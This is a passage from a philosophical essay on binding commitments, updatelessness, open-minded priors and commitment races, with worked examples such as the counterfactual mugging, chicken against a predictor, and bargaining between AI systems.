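| Hitchhiker, in the city | Alive, $1,000 poorer | Probably dead in the desert | Keep it | Keep it |
| Toxin, after payment | $1,000,000 and a day's illness | Nothing gained or lost | Keep it | Keep it |
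| Counterfactual mugging, on tails | $100 poorer | Nothing gained or lost | Drop it | Keep it |
| Schmied's bomb, in plain view | Burns to death | Hours of cleaning | Drop it | Keep it |

They differ when a plan was a good bet and the bet has lost. An agent who follows Gauthier avoids the worst outcomes, but she can't gain from such bets. If Omega knows that she will drop the plan on tails, she gets nothing on heads either. This is true whether she drops it because she has reinterpreted her commitment or because she thinks it no longer binds her.

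The distinction matters to the agent because the two excuses need different evidence. To show that the commitment was misstated, she has to show what its author would have wanted from the earlier standpoint. To use Gauthier's condition, she can grant that the author wanted her to pay, and compare how things have turned out with how they would have gone without the plan. Gauthier also allows, in a note, that someone may reasonably change her mind if the situation differs significantly from what she had reasonable grounds to expect. The coin landing tails is not such a difference, because the author knew it would happen half the time.

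### Readings that favour the reader

The test is only as reliable as the person applying it, and she usually has a stake in the answer. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, recalls an early film of *Moby Dick* in which a whale has severed Captain Ahab's leg. Three seamen hold him down while the blacksmith approaches with a red-hot iron to cauterise the stump. Ahab begs them in clear language not to do it, though he fully understands what an untreated wound will do. Schelling thinks nobody doubts that the sailors were right to ignore him, and Ahab later shows no sign of resenting it.

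Suppose Ahab had asked the sailors beforehand to hold him down. If he then begged them to stop, that would not mean he had misstated the request, because the exception "unless I beg you to stop" would excuse the sailors in the situation for which he needed them. He would certainly have accepted the exception "unless the wound has already closed", because he would have lost nothing by it.

Schelling asks whether we must keep a promise to restrain someone who later releases us from it. In familiar cases, such as a drunk friend who wants his car keys back, we usually feel obliged to the earlier self, who will ask us tomorrow to explain what we did. But Schelling admits he is biased about whether people should get up when the alarm rings: "I write only when I am awake". The test for misstatement has a similar bias, because it always relies on what the self who made the commitment meant. It can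 show that someone who resolved to give up cigarettes meant to include today, but not that she should keep trying. Schelling thinks some attempts to quit are so likely to fail that surrender is preferable.

A later self can also avoid the test by never admitting that she wants an exception. Schwenkler (2024), in *How Temptation Works*, argues that philosophers have concentrated on people who unreasonably change their minds and have overlooked people who break a decision without revoking it. For example, Schwenkler decides to finish a section of a paper before teaching at noon, but spends the morning on coffee, email, a chapter of a new book, a talk with a colleague and some reformatting of the bibliography, justifying each with a word like "only" or "just". Schwenkler ends up with one new paragraph and a footnote, without ever having decided not to write.

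This is possible because a decision rarely settles exactly what counts as carrying it out. For someone who has resolved to run every day, an easy twenty-minute jog may be enough on a bad day, so when he is tired he can persuade himself that twice around the block is enough. Holton's remedy for temptation, which is to refuse to reconsider a resolution, doesn't help him, because he thinks he is keeping the resolution and so isn't reconsidering it. Schwenkler adds that people in this position avoid noticing some things, such as the time, and cultivate thoughts that justify what they already want to do.

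Writing the exception down helps, because "I will run every day, unless I would rather not" is hard to mistake for the original resolution. It helps less when no single act is a violation. Someone who has resolved not to drink too much on a night out doesn't break the resolution with her first drink, and she may never reach a drink that clearly breaks it. She has to apply the test to the whole evening rather than to each drink.

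Sharper rules are an obvious remedy, and the psychiatrist George Ainslie argues that personal rules work best when they are clear-cut. Someone who treats each choice as a precedent for later ones needs to know when she has broken her rule, and that is easier with "no wine on weekdays" than with "drink moderately". Schwenkler agrees that specific rules often help but denies that they remove the problem. A writer who vows not to check his phone or leave his office until he has a full draft can still stare out of the window, or decide that some rough notes are a draft. A rule strict enough to prevent this may also forbid the breaks that help him write.

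*Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) explains why a person might hold herself to a rule when nobody else is watching. In the model, she is unsure how strong her will is, and she later remembers what she did better than why she did it, so she treats her past conduct as evidence about herself. A lapse lowers her confidence that she can resist temptation, which makes resisting seem less worthwhile the next time. Her fear of setting that precedent gives her a reason to resist now.

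Some invented numbers show how this works for the diner with the one-glass policy. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that her will is strong or weak. A strong-willed diner takes the second glass on 10% of evenings and a weak-willed one on 60%. If she takes it tonight, the probability that her will is strong falls from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 14%.

Now suppose she has the excuse that it has been a hard day. If a strong-willed diner would take the glass with this excuse on 10% of evenings and a weak-willed one on 50%, her confidence that she is strong-willed still falls from 50% to about 17%, because finding such an excuse is a sign of a weak will. But if both kinds of diner would take the second glass when a power cut stops them from working, she learns nothing about her will by taking it, and her confidence stays at 50%.

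That holds only if she later remembers the power cut. If she remembers only the second glass, her confidence falls to 14% again, so she may do better to refuse an exception the author would gladly have included. Bénabou and Tirole find that such fears can lead people to adopt excessively rigid rules, which they connect with miserliness, overwork and anorexia.

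## What if the author overlooked a possibility or began from a bad prior?

The test for misstatement depends on how likely a case seemed to the author beforehand. If she never thought of the case, she assigned it no likelihood, and if she did consider it, she may have badly misjudged how likely it was. A later self who wants to follow the policy that was best ex ante must therefore decide whether to use the beliefs the author had or the beliefs she should have had.

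### Possibilities nobody thought of

A policy can allow for facts its author doesn't know, as long as she knows what they might be. The agent in the counterfactual mugging can't tell how the coin will land, but she can decide in advance what to do on heads and on tails. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson describe a conservationist who overlooks a possibility. She is thinking of releasing a moth to eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus, and she allows for two outcomes: the moth eats the cactus, or it doesn't. It never occurs to her that the moth might eat native plants and become a pest itself, so she can't give that outcome a probability or plan for it.

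Steele and Stefánsson count someone as aware of a possibility if she could take it into account in her decision without gathering evidence or reflecting further. She may be unaware of it because she has forgotten something familiar, or because she lacks the concepts, as early industrialists did when they failed to allow for a global greenhouse effect. Her awareness grows when she conceives of the missing possibility.

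Bayesian conditionalization, the usual rule for learning, doesn't cover overlooked possibilities. Under this rule, someone who learns E changes her credence in X to c(X & E) / c(E), where *c* stands for her old credences. If she was certain that one of two things was true, she had no credence left for a third, and no evidence can change that under this rule. In *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, Pettigrew (2022) imagines that you think your friend Jan must be a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. If you learn that Jan isn't a conservative, you scale up your other two credences. If you instead acquire the concept "leftist", you have no old credence in that possibility to scale.

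One popular proposal, Reverse Bayesianism, keeps the ratios between your old credences. If you gave three views a third each and now add "leftist" at a quarter, the other three get a quarter each. The proposal doesn't settle how much "leftist" should get, and Pettigrew thinks it fails as a general rule. Suppose you discover that there are two kinds of liberal and have no idea how common any of the four resulting views is. You might reasonably give each a quarter, which makes "liberal" twice as likely as "conservative", although they used to be equal. You could defend this by saying you would have started with these credences if you had known of all four views.

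Greco (2025) argues in *Humility and Complexity* that only a logically omniscient agent could avoid the problem by giving every coherent hypothesis some probability from the start. An agent who knew which hypotheses she was missing could add them, as *Unintended Consequences* (2026) points out, but an agent may know only that she is missing some. She can reserve some probability for "something I haven't thought of", and this may make her more careful about what she commits to, but this doesn't settle what she should do when she meets the particular thing she hadn't thought of.

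### Why commit before thinking it through?

An author could avoid many oversights by thinking longer before she commits, but Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, explains why she may be afraid to.

Kokotajlo considers agents who choose only by expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. Such agents give in to credible threats, and they make threats whenever they expect others to give in. If two of them play chicken, the first to throw away the steering wheel wins. Being first here means committing before you learn what the other side has committed to, rather than acting earlier by the clock, and you can learn that just by thinking about the other side. Each agent therefore has a motive to commit early and think later, although both would do better if both learned more before committing.

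*The Commitment Races problem* describes two AI systems that alter themselves early on to heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, and the other to demand more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which are two standard definitions of a fair bargain. Years later they meet and end up in all-out war. To use invented numbers, suppose two systems have $100 to divide, but the second has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, so each gets $50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could hope for, so the first gets $66.67 and the second $33.33. If the first follows Kalai-Smorodinsky and insists on $66.67, while the second follows Nash and insists on $50, each will consider the other's demand bullying.

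Kokotajlo argues that even otherwise clever agents might make a commitment with such an obvious flaw, because the pressure to be first pushes them to commit while they still know little, when they may be less clever than the people who can see the flaw.

Kokotajlo also recalls a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. It would have gone badly if she had been able to bind herself. When Kokotajlo first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on. He later wrote, "I am now glad that I couldn't actually commit to anything then." His resolution was a self-specifying commitment. If it had bound him, its requirements would have depended on what he believed that day, as a beginner in the subject.

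### Closed-minded and open-minded agents

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) ask what an updateless agent should do when she becomes aware of a possibility that would have changed her commitment. A closed-minded agent keeps her plan anyway, while an open-minded agent works out which prior she should have started with, given everything she can now conceive of, and follows the policy that would have been best under that prior.

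A player can't always be closed-minded. If she discovers mid-game that the rules forbid a move her plan depends on, she has to either be open-minded this once or follow the permitted plan closest to her original one.

The main example is a game of chicken between Alice and a predictor who foresees her policy perfectly. The predictor moves first, by daring (driving straight) or swerving, and Alice sees this before she moves. If she dares and the predictor swerves, she gets 0, her best result. If she swerves after the predictor dares, she gets −1. If both dare, she gets −10. A normal predictor dares if it foresees that Alice would swerve in response, and otherwise swerves. Alice should plan to dare whatever happens, because a normal predictor will foresee this and swerve.

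Now add a "crazy" predictor, who dares regardless of Alice's policy, and let *p* be the prior probability that she is facing one. If she always dares, she expects

(1 − p) × 0 + p × (−10) = −10p.

If she plans to swerve when the predictor dares, the normal predictor dares too, so she gets −1 from both kinds of predictor. Swerving is the better policy only if *p* is more than 1/10. Always daring is worth −0.5 if *p* is 1/20, so she should dare, but it is worth −5 if *p* is 1/2, so she should swerve.

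When the game begins, Alice has never thought of crazy predictors, which dare regardless of what she does. She plans always to dare and is certain that the predictor will swerve. She realises that it might be crazy only after it dares. If she is closed-minded, she dares anyway. If she is open-minded, she asks what probability *p* she should have given to the predictor being crazy. If she divides probability equally between the types she can think of, she sets *p* to 1/2 and swerves. Macé and colleagues call this rule unrealistic, and suggest that Alice might instead consider how evolution or some similar process could have produced crazy predictors. If that leads her to 1/20, she sticks to her plan and dares.

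She then crashes, and she can work this out in advance, because if the normal predictor never errs and she is going to dare, only a crazy predictor would have dared. An agent who took this evidence into account would swerve whatever *p* was. Open-minded Alice still dares, because she has added a new possibility to her prior but refuses to update that prior on what she sees. She is in the same position as the agent who takes the box with the bomb, and critics of that choice will object to hers too.

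The method therefore depends on how Alice sets her new prior, which Macé and colleagues leave open. Revising priors in this way can cause problems even for an agent who only wants accurate beliefs. The term "open-minded" comes from a theory by Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn about adding hypotheses during an inquiry. In *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, Sterkenburg and de Heide show that an agent who follows this theory loses the usual guarantee that her beliefs will converge on the truth, though they also offer a revised version that preserves a form of the guarantee.

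### When an opponent supplies the new possibility

A normal predictor can take advantage of open-minded Alice. Suppose it knows that she would give crazy predictors a prior of 1/2 if she thought of them. It dares so that she will think of them, and she swerves. She gets −1, but would have gotten 0 against the same predictor if she had been closed-minded.

Macé and colleagues define a variant that prevents this. An unexploitable open-minded agent revises her policy when her awareness grows, unless doing so would let someone exploit her, in which case she keeps the policies she had already accepted. In this game, she always dares. The table shows what Alice gets from each policy.

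| Policy | From a normal predictor | From a crazy predictor | Expected if p = 1/20 | Expected if p = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −10 | −0.5 | −5 |
| Swerve when the predictor dares | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

No policy gets her both 0 from the normal predictor and −1 from the crazy one, because she deters the first only if she would respond to a dare by daring, and survives the second only if she swerves. The two aims conflict whenever an opponent gains by making the agent aware of something and the policy that is best given that awareness leaves her worse off against that opponent.

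The same conflict arises in the test for misstatement. If *p* is 1/2, the author would have included the exception "unless the predictor may be crazy", but a normal predictor who foresaw that exception would have withheld the benefit. The open-minded agent treats the lost benefit as a loss for the author to weigh, while the unexploitable agent treats it as enough to reject the exception. Weighing it seems better here, because rejecting the exception would have Alice accept an expected loss of 5 to avoid a certain loss of 1.

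Macé and colleagues also prefer the exploitable version. They argue that if Alice endorses her new prior, she should want the policy that is best by that prior, even though this policy sometimes lets others exploit her. Under *Open-minded updatelessness*, they add that she is no worse off than if she had known about crazy predictors from the start, because she would have chosen to swerve then too, and normal predictors would have exploited that.

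A commenter there, Dagon, objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value in the game of chicken. If Alice believes that she is moving first against a rational opponent, she should commit to daring, and an escape clause only weakens her position. Dagon argued that adding irrational opponents changes the game. The authors replied that "crazy" opponents need not be irrational, since they might have committed themselves earlier based on a fairness principle that Alice has never heard of. The authors described Alice's willingness to revise her commitment as deference to a later self who is aware of more.

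Kokotajlo, in the same discussion, suspected that open-mindedness only shifts the commitment race elsewhere. Someone who knows that Alice is open-minded can threaten her in a way she has never imagined, wait for her to become aware of it, and get her to concede. The authors replied that others gain only by making her aware of things she would have wanted to know about beforehand.

This reply is convincing if Alice's new prior reflects how common such opponents are. But if she gives half her credence to every new type of opponent she hears of, anyone who can invent a new type can extract a concession from her. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) studies a related problem in contract theory, in which a principal may become aware of types of contractor with higher costs than she had imagined, and the contractor may have a motive to tell her about them. The model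 therefore restricts how she extends her beliefs to types she can't rule out given the other side's incentives. Such a filter wouldn't help Alice in the game of chicken, because a normal predictor who expects her to swerve and a crazy one both have reason to dare.

She may even want to become closed-minded, but according to Macé and colleagues, she has reason to only if being open-minded takes too much computation, if she fears ending up with beliefs or preferences she doesn't now endorse, or if others treat closed-minded agents differently. The last condition brings back the race, because opponents may find a fixed policy easier to predict and so more convincing.

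### Paying for ever on one toss

A prior can also mislead an agent by including too many possibilities, rather than lacking one as Alice's first prior did. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) begins with a version of the counterfactual mugging in which Omega tosses the coin only once but comes back every week. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks for the $100 every week. Had it landed heads, the $10,000 payment would also have been weekly.

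Paying has an expected value of $4,950 a week when judged from before the toss, so an agent who follows UDT pays for ever. (Demski assumes that the agent can afford it, values money in proportion to its amount and discounts the future, so that the totals stay finite.) By the hundredth week, she has given away $10,000. Demski suspects that many readers who would happily pay in the first week will by then feel foolish for giving so much to a world that never existed. For anyone who still wouldn't mind, the example can be changed so that Omega uses a digit of a mathematical constant instead of a coin, which means the other outcome was never logically possible.

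Demski thinks people misapply UDT to such problems by assuming that the agent's prior matches the probabilities in the story. A more realistic agent would start with a much broader prior and learn over time that she is dealing with Omega. Under UDT, she chooses by her original prior rather than by what she has learned, so she pays only if nothing else in that prior outweighs paying.

A bad prior could easily lead the author to refuse Omega. Suppose she began with a 50% chance of living on Earth and a 50% chance of living in Lizard World, where lizards give a reward worth L to anyone whose policy is to refuse Omega on Earth. A policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth 0.5 × L, so she refuses if L is more than $4,950, even after a lifetime of evidence that she lives on Earth. If she gave Lizard World only a one-in-a-million chance, she would still refuse if the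 reward were more than about $4.95 billion.

No-mega, the predictor who rewards refusers, raised a similar difficulty, but the agent might meet No-mega, whereas she knows she will never meet the lizards. She still can't easily leave them out of her prior, because she needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world she lives in, and a broad prior contains many strange worlds.

Demski formulates two conditions that would let the author learn. Let Pₙ be her original prior updated on everything she has observed up to time *n*. "Learning-UDT" requires that for every *n* there be a time after which all her decisions are best according to Pₙ. Under "Eventual Learning", she follows UDT at time *t* with the prior P₍f(t)₎, where f(t) may lag behind *t* but must increase without limit, so she eventually takes every observation into account.

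Suppose she updates on everything with a delay of one year. She pays Omega for 52 weeks after the toss, which costs her $5,200, and then stops. The expected value of this policy before the toss is 52 × $4,950 = $257,400, so she still gains a great deal from being partly updateless. If Omega tosses a new coin each week, she keeps paying, because each toss is too recent for her to have updated on it. This is the kind of behaviour Demski wants. An agent with no delay would also satisfy Learning-UDT, but she would never pay.

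### Is the prior a good reason?

Demski doesn't fully endorse Eventual Learning, and voices the objections through an imaginary, committed Bayesian. The Bayesian argues that an agent who follows UDT gives up money in one branch only for a good reason, a larger gain in another. If she stops paying after a year, she ignores that reason. She also becomes inconsistent over time, because before the toss she would have wanted to bind herself to paying for longer. She could instead adopt a prior that excludes Lizard World and endless muggings, but she would be deluding herself unless reality excludes them too.

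Demski grants, for the sake of argument, that reality does not exclude them, but argues that a reason based on the prior is good only if the prior is good. Demski also knows of no theorem showing that UDT agents would choose to remain UDT agents. If Demski can see that a broad prior prevents learning, a rational agent can presumably see it too and change herself accordingly.

The interlocutor replies that an agent must trust her own prior, which is the most accurate description of the world she can give. Demski says this follows only if she can write out the alternatives in full. Alice can believe that Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers, or that her own will be more accurate next year, without knowing what those beliefs are. The interlocutor says that Alice can treat Bob's beliefs as evidence when she learns them, without changing her prior. Demski answers that she would then have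 to consider in advance every set of beliefs he might have. If his beliefs are at least as complex as hers, she may not be able to represent them within her own.

The argument relies on a thought experiment in which engineers know the correct human utility function and can build an AI that follows UDT, but still have to choose its prior. The interlocutor recommends our own prior, because a broader one would have the AI make sacrifices for worlds we don't believe in, and a better informed one would have it refuse trades we would endorse. But we don't know exactly what our prior is. Suppose we have narrowed it down to two candidates, and the AI could find out which is ours. If it instead split its credence equally between them and never updated, the result might be catastrophic by the standards of our actual prior. The interlocutor agrees that the AI should find out which prior is ours and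 act on what it learns.

Demski replies that we are in the same position as the AI. We are still finding out which prior we endorse, so we should revise the prior we use as we learn more about which one is right. Accuracy alone can't settle which prior is right. The most accurate prior for the mugging would give tails a probability of 100%, and paying would then make no sense. People who call the coin fair must be judging priors by some other standard.

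If Demski is right, someone who has made the great commitment can revise her prior without breaking the commitment, because "would have been best" always referred to a standard she was still working out. But she can also use this as an excuse. By the hundredth week, she would want to conclude that the prior she really endorses gave tails a 99.9% chance. Demski gives reasons to think some condition separates what we should update on from what we shouldn't, but doesn't claim to have found it. Until someone finds it, a person who has made the commitment can at least ask whether she would endorse the new prior if she didn't know how the coin had landed.

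The meaning of "open-minded" has widened. Macé and colleagues let an agent revise its prior only when its awareness grows. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a topic page that Demski edited in May 2026, uses the term for any approach that allows some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence.

### Treating hypotheses as parties to a bargain

Demski's essay also suggests a way to limit how much the agent must give up in one possible world for the sake of another, by treating the branches as if they were people bargaining. Suppose the agent has $500 and Omega will come five times, using the same coin toss each time. Following Nash's bargaining solution, she maximises the product of her final wealth on heads and her final wealth on tails, rather than her expected wealth.

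| Times she pays | Wealth on heads | Wealth on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

She pays twice and then refuses. Demski admits that this is a toy analysis. Real negotiators on the tails side would have no reason to agree to anything, because the heads side can offer them nothing in return.

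*Geometric UDT*, which Demski published in November 2025, turns the suggestion into a definite rule. In its main example, an AI's designers think humans are equally likely to value puppies or rainbows. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. The AI can find out which they value within three seconds. If it does, and acts on the answer, the expected value is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95, compared with 50 for always making rainbows.

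Suppose that people who value rainbows care equally about what the AI makes and what it would have made if people had valued puppies, and vice versa. Always making rainbows is then worth 0.5 × 200 = 100, while finding out what people value is still worth 95. An AI that followed UDT would make rainbows even after learning that people wanted puppies.

Demski's rule starts from a fallback, which is what an agent who updates normally would do. It then selects the policy that maximises the product of the gains over the fallback under each hypothesis. The rule excludes an all-rainbow policy because that policy would be worth nothing if people value puppies, whereas the fallback would be worth 90. In this example, no policy can improve on the fallback under one hypothesis without doing worse under the other, so the AI follows the fallback. Where a policy can improve on it under both, the chosen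 policy is still the best one by some prior, which Demski calls "fair", in contrast to the "honest" prior that the agent began with.

One commenter asked why the AI shouldn't make rainbows, if people don't care which world is actual and rainbows are easier to make. Demski answered that the probabilities represent our uncertainty about our true values, and we would do better to satisfy those values, whatever they are, than to maximise an average. Another commenter noticed that the product of two losses is positive, so the rule also has to exclude policies that leave hypotheses worse off. Demski conceded a more serious weakness. If two hypotheses are exact opposites, one can't gain unless the other loses, so the best available product is zero and the rule can't choose between the fallback and policies that help all the other hypotheses.

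The rule doesn't settle the original mugging either, because the answer depends on how you divide the prior into hypotheses. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying leaves the agent $100 worse off than the fallback under tails, so she refuses. If a single hypothesis covers both outcomes of a fair toss, paying beats the fallback by $4,950 on average, so she pays. Demski suggests weighting hypotheses by their probability to make the division matter less, but no weight can turn the loss under tails into a gain.

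### What should the agent refuse to update on?

Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, doubts that any such scheme can avoid the underlying trade-off. If an agent lets her action depend on a piece of information, she can respond better to the world, but an opponent who foresees this may be able to manipulate her. If she ignores the information, she can't be manipulated in that way, but she may do something foolish. Learning everything and then deciding what to use doesn't help, because that decision would itself depend on everything she had learned.

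Yudkowsky objected in the comments that updateless agents never need to avoid information, because they can learn anything and respond to it as their past selves would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said that the problem is what the past self would have wanted, which depends entirely on her prior. No rule that holds for all priors can determine which information should affect her actions.

The earlier game of chicken shows how much a prior can matter. Each driver loses 100 in a crash, and if only one swerves, she loses 1 and the other gains 5. Suppose each driver has to commit before learning anything about the other, and gives probability *q* to the other swerving. Going straight is worth 5*q* − 100(1 − *q*) and swerving is worth −(1 − *q*), so going straight is better if *q* is more than 99/104, or about 95.2%. A driver who puts *q* at 94% therefore commits to swerving, but at 96% she would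 commit to going straight. If both drivers put it at 96%, they each follow the best policy by their own priors and crash.

Soto thinks that open-minded updatelessness leaves this trade-off in place and is only a way to explore which partial commitments look safe from what we now know. A later commenter defended open-mindedness by arguing that if the agent knows of a specific reason why it would harm her, such as an opponent who punishes it, her open-minded prior already includes that reason, and the best policy under that prior may be to stop being open-minded. If she knows of no such reason, it would be arbitrary to assume one. This argument supports open-mindedness as a standard for judging policies, but it doesn't help the two drivers, who have no time to become aware of anything before they commit.

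Kokotajlo raised a further problem in the discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness*. An agent who judges by a reconstructed prior has to set aside her empirical evidence but keep what she has worked out by reasoning. But she can also discover an opponent's commitment by reasoning, and then she faces the same pressure to give in and the same motive to stop thinking early. On this view, going updateless solves at most the empirical half of the problem. Kokotajlo also doubted that empirical and logical evidence are distinct. Macé and colleagues accepted that nobody knows how to assign priors to logical facts, such as whether a particular digit of pi is even, but considered this a difficulty for every theory that needs such priors.

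One commenter on Soto's post suggested, as a compromise, updating on the results of calculations but not on observations. An agent who did this would never have a reason to avoid thinking. Soto replied that there may be no sharp line between the two, and that other agents may still try to profit by committing before they think. A later review of Demski's essay on LessWrong takes a position similar to the commenter's. The reviewer says that nobody can both stick to a prior forever and learn, and recommends sticking to it about physics but not about logic. An agent who takes this advice pays Omega $100 when she loses a coin toss. If the bet is on a digit of pi that she has already calculated, she keeps her $100, and an Omega that foresees this won't offer her the $10,000 when the digit goes the other way.

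## Does "the best commitment" pick out exactly one policy?

An agent may know which prior she endorses and exactly what she was trying to do, and still find that "whatever it would have been best to commit to" doesn't pick out a policy. It does so only if one policy is better than all the others. Sometimes every policy has a better alternative. In other cases, her best policy depends on what someone else has committed to, and that person's best commitment depends on hers.

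### When every commitment has a better rival

Eve, to whom Satan offers an apple in infinitely many pieces, has no best commitment. If she binds herself to take the first *n* pieces, each worth half as much as the one before, and no more, she gets

1/2 + 1/4 + ... + 1/2ⁿ = 1 − 2⁻ⁿ.

Ten pieces are worth about 0.9990 and eleven about 0.9995. She stays in Eden if she takes any finite number of pieces, but taking one more would always be better.

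Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, point out that giving Eve the power to bind herself doesn't remove this difficulty. It puts her in the position of someone who chooses all her pieces at once, who has no best choice either. They trace the contrary intuition to finite cases. If your green trousers go better than any others with everything else you might wear, your best outfit includes them. But that reasoning requires a best outfit to exist. Eve has no best set of pieces, so even though each piece of the apple is worth taking, it doesn't follow that she should take them all.

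Meacham mentions that where no act is best, decision theory could require only an act that is good enough, or it could rank acts as better or worse without naming a best one. Arntzenius and colleagues suggest "pick a large number" as a vague guideline for cases like Eve's, where the total value has a ceiling, but they don't think it always helps. Suppose God lets you live for any finite time you name, and each extra year is worth as much to you as the last. There is then no ceiling to get close to, and whether a number counts as large depends on an arbitrary threshold. One can say only that some requests are better than others, as asking for two years is better than asking for one.

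Eve's ceiling is 1. If she is content to come within 0.01 of it, seven pieces are enough (0.992) and six are not (0.984). Any larger finite number is also enough, so "a good enough commitment" describes infinitely many policies. This is dangerous if she leaves the choice of number to her later self. When offered the eighth piece, her later self can truthfully say that a policy of taking eight is good enough, and she can say the same of the ninth and every piece after it. She never reaches a piece at which she has to stop, so she takes them all and loses Eden.

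The test for misstatement can lead her to the same end. Suppose she committed to taking ten pieces. She would gladly have included the exception "unless Satan offers me an eleventh, in which case I will take that too", and no predictor would have withheld anything because of it. The same is true of the twelfth piece and every piece after it. Like the traveller with twenty excuses, she can avoid this only by asking what would happen if she accepted every exception as well justified as this one.

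Eve can instead fix a rule that gives one number, such as "the smallest number that brings me within 0.01 of the ceiling". All her later selves will then work out that the number is seven. If she had chosen 0.001, they would get ten, and only her choice makes one threshold the right one. Her commitment works because she specified a detail that the phrase "whatever it would have been best to commit to" was supposed to save her from specifying.

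She would also need extraordinary resolve, because even a tiny chance of lapsing would ruin her, a point Arntzenius and colleagues credit to Jamie Dreier. If she had an independent one-in-ten-million chance of accepting each later piece, she would accept infinitely many with probability 1. Once we account for these lapses, every commitment she could make ends in expulsion.

### Is it best to demand $9?

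An agent with finitely many options always has one that is at least as good as any other, but she may be unable to identify it without knowing about other people. The reader who asked, under *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, whether they had just committed themselves to demanding $9 out of $10 added, "i guess it would be good to have done so". Whether that commitment would be good depends on who they are bargaining with.

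In a game simpler than the ultimatum game, two people have $10 to divide, and each commits to demanding a whole number of dollars from 1 to 9. If the demands add up to $10 or less, each person gets what she demanded. Otherwise neither gets anything. The best commitment depends on the other person's. It is $9 against a commitment to $1, $5 against $5, and $1 against $9. Each of the nine pairs of demands that add up to exactly $10 is a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither player would gain by changing only her own choice. If both people conclude that it would have been good to commit to $9, neither gets anything.

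Statistics about the population may not be enough to determine which commitment is best. Suppose half of all people have made Schmied's great commitment and the rest accept whatever the other side leaves them. Someone who has made the great commitment, and doesn't yet know whom she will meet, wants to know which demand it would have been best to commit to. The table shows what she can expect.

| Her demand | If the others who made the great commitment demand $9 | If they demand $5 |
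|---|---|---|
| $9 | $4.50 | $4.50 |
| $5 | $2.50 | $5.00 |
| $1 | $1.00 | $1.00 |

The best demand is $9 if the others demand $9, and $5 if they demand $5. So the great commitment requires whichever of these amounts the people who have made it generally think it requires.

She could escape this circle if she knew that everyone who has made the commitment will reason to the same number. She would then choose $5, because everyone choosing $9 yields $4.50 and everyone choosing $5 yields $5. An FDT agent reasons this way when she treats her choice and the other side's as outputs of the same function.

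In a forum debate about bargaining between advanced AI systems, one participant argued that nobody is entitled to rely on this, so a general commitment to good policies doesn't solve bargaining. The other side may never consult FDT or a similar theory, and even if it does, it is unlikely to make a high-stakes decision just by following that theory. An agent may also have a motive to reason differently from its counterpart. If the counterpart would respond to a fixed demand for $9 by settling for $1, an agent that reasons differently and makes that demand gains $4 over an equal split.

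An opponent replied that agents can have other reasons to be moderate. One agent may know the other's source code and learn by simulating it that the other will refuse a high demand. Or it may have evidence or first-principles arguments that most agents accept only a roughly fair division. The critic agreed that both possibilities were important, but thought the first kind of reasoning could work in either direction. If I should lower my demand because I see that you have committed to refusing it, then by the same reasoning you should accept it because you see that I have committed to making it. Insisting on a fair share from everyone is also risky, since some agents may have committed to high demands.

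The opponent also suspected an inconsistency. The critic had said that CDT agents can get the advantages of FDT by committing ahead of time to whatever would be good for them. If so, they should get FDT's success in bargaining too. The critic answered by distinguishing an agent that others treat better because they can observe its commitments from an agent that never had the chance to influence anyone but acts as would have been useful if it had. Only the first reliably benefits. An agent that starts to think about bargaining before it has announced a credible policy hasn't yet given its counterpart anything to respond to.

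The critic seems right about what a general commitment can achieve. The replies give reasons to expect many agents to settle near an equal split, but those reasons are about what other agents are like and would apply equally to someone who had made no general commitment. However, the criticism applies only to the claim that advanced agents would *always* avoid disastrous bargaining failures, and it doesn't show that such failures are likely.

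### Making a clash less costly

When incompatible commitments can't be ruled out, one way to limit the damage is to concede with a carefully chosen probability. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a forum post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), proposes another. Each side commits to demanding a share of a pie without looking at the other's commitment. It also commits to destroying whatever the other side takes beyond what that demand leaves, plus half a point more for every point by which its own share falls short of its demand.

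Suppose both sides demand *d* per cent, and let *x* be the percentage each ends up with. Each side leaves the other 100 − *d*, and then destroys half of its own shortfall, so

x = (100 − d) − (d − x)/2, which gives x = 200 − 3d.

If both sides demand 51%, each gets 47%, the figure in the post. If both demand 55%, each gets 35%, and if both demand two-thirds, neither gets anything. Small misjudgements therefore do little harm under the scheme, but two people who each demand nine-tenths of the pie are no better off than they would be without it.

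The extra penalty makes excessive demands risky. If a side destroyed only what the other took beyond 49%, the other could demand 70% at no risk. It would get 70% if the first side turned out to want only 30%, and otherwise it would still keep 49%, the most it could have gotten anyway.

The post's author had thought that agents could avoid trouble by not simulating each other before committing, but later found a possibly fatal flaw. An agent might add an exception to its commitment: yield to an opponent who became immovable before it could have known that I would yield. The exception passes the test for misstatement because the agent making the commitment would want it, to avoid a pointless fight, and no opponent could have been relying on it. But if agents generally include it, opponents who bind themselves in ignorance do better than those who think first, and the commitment race may start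 again.

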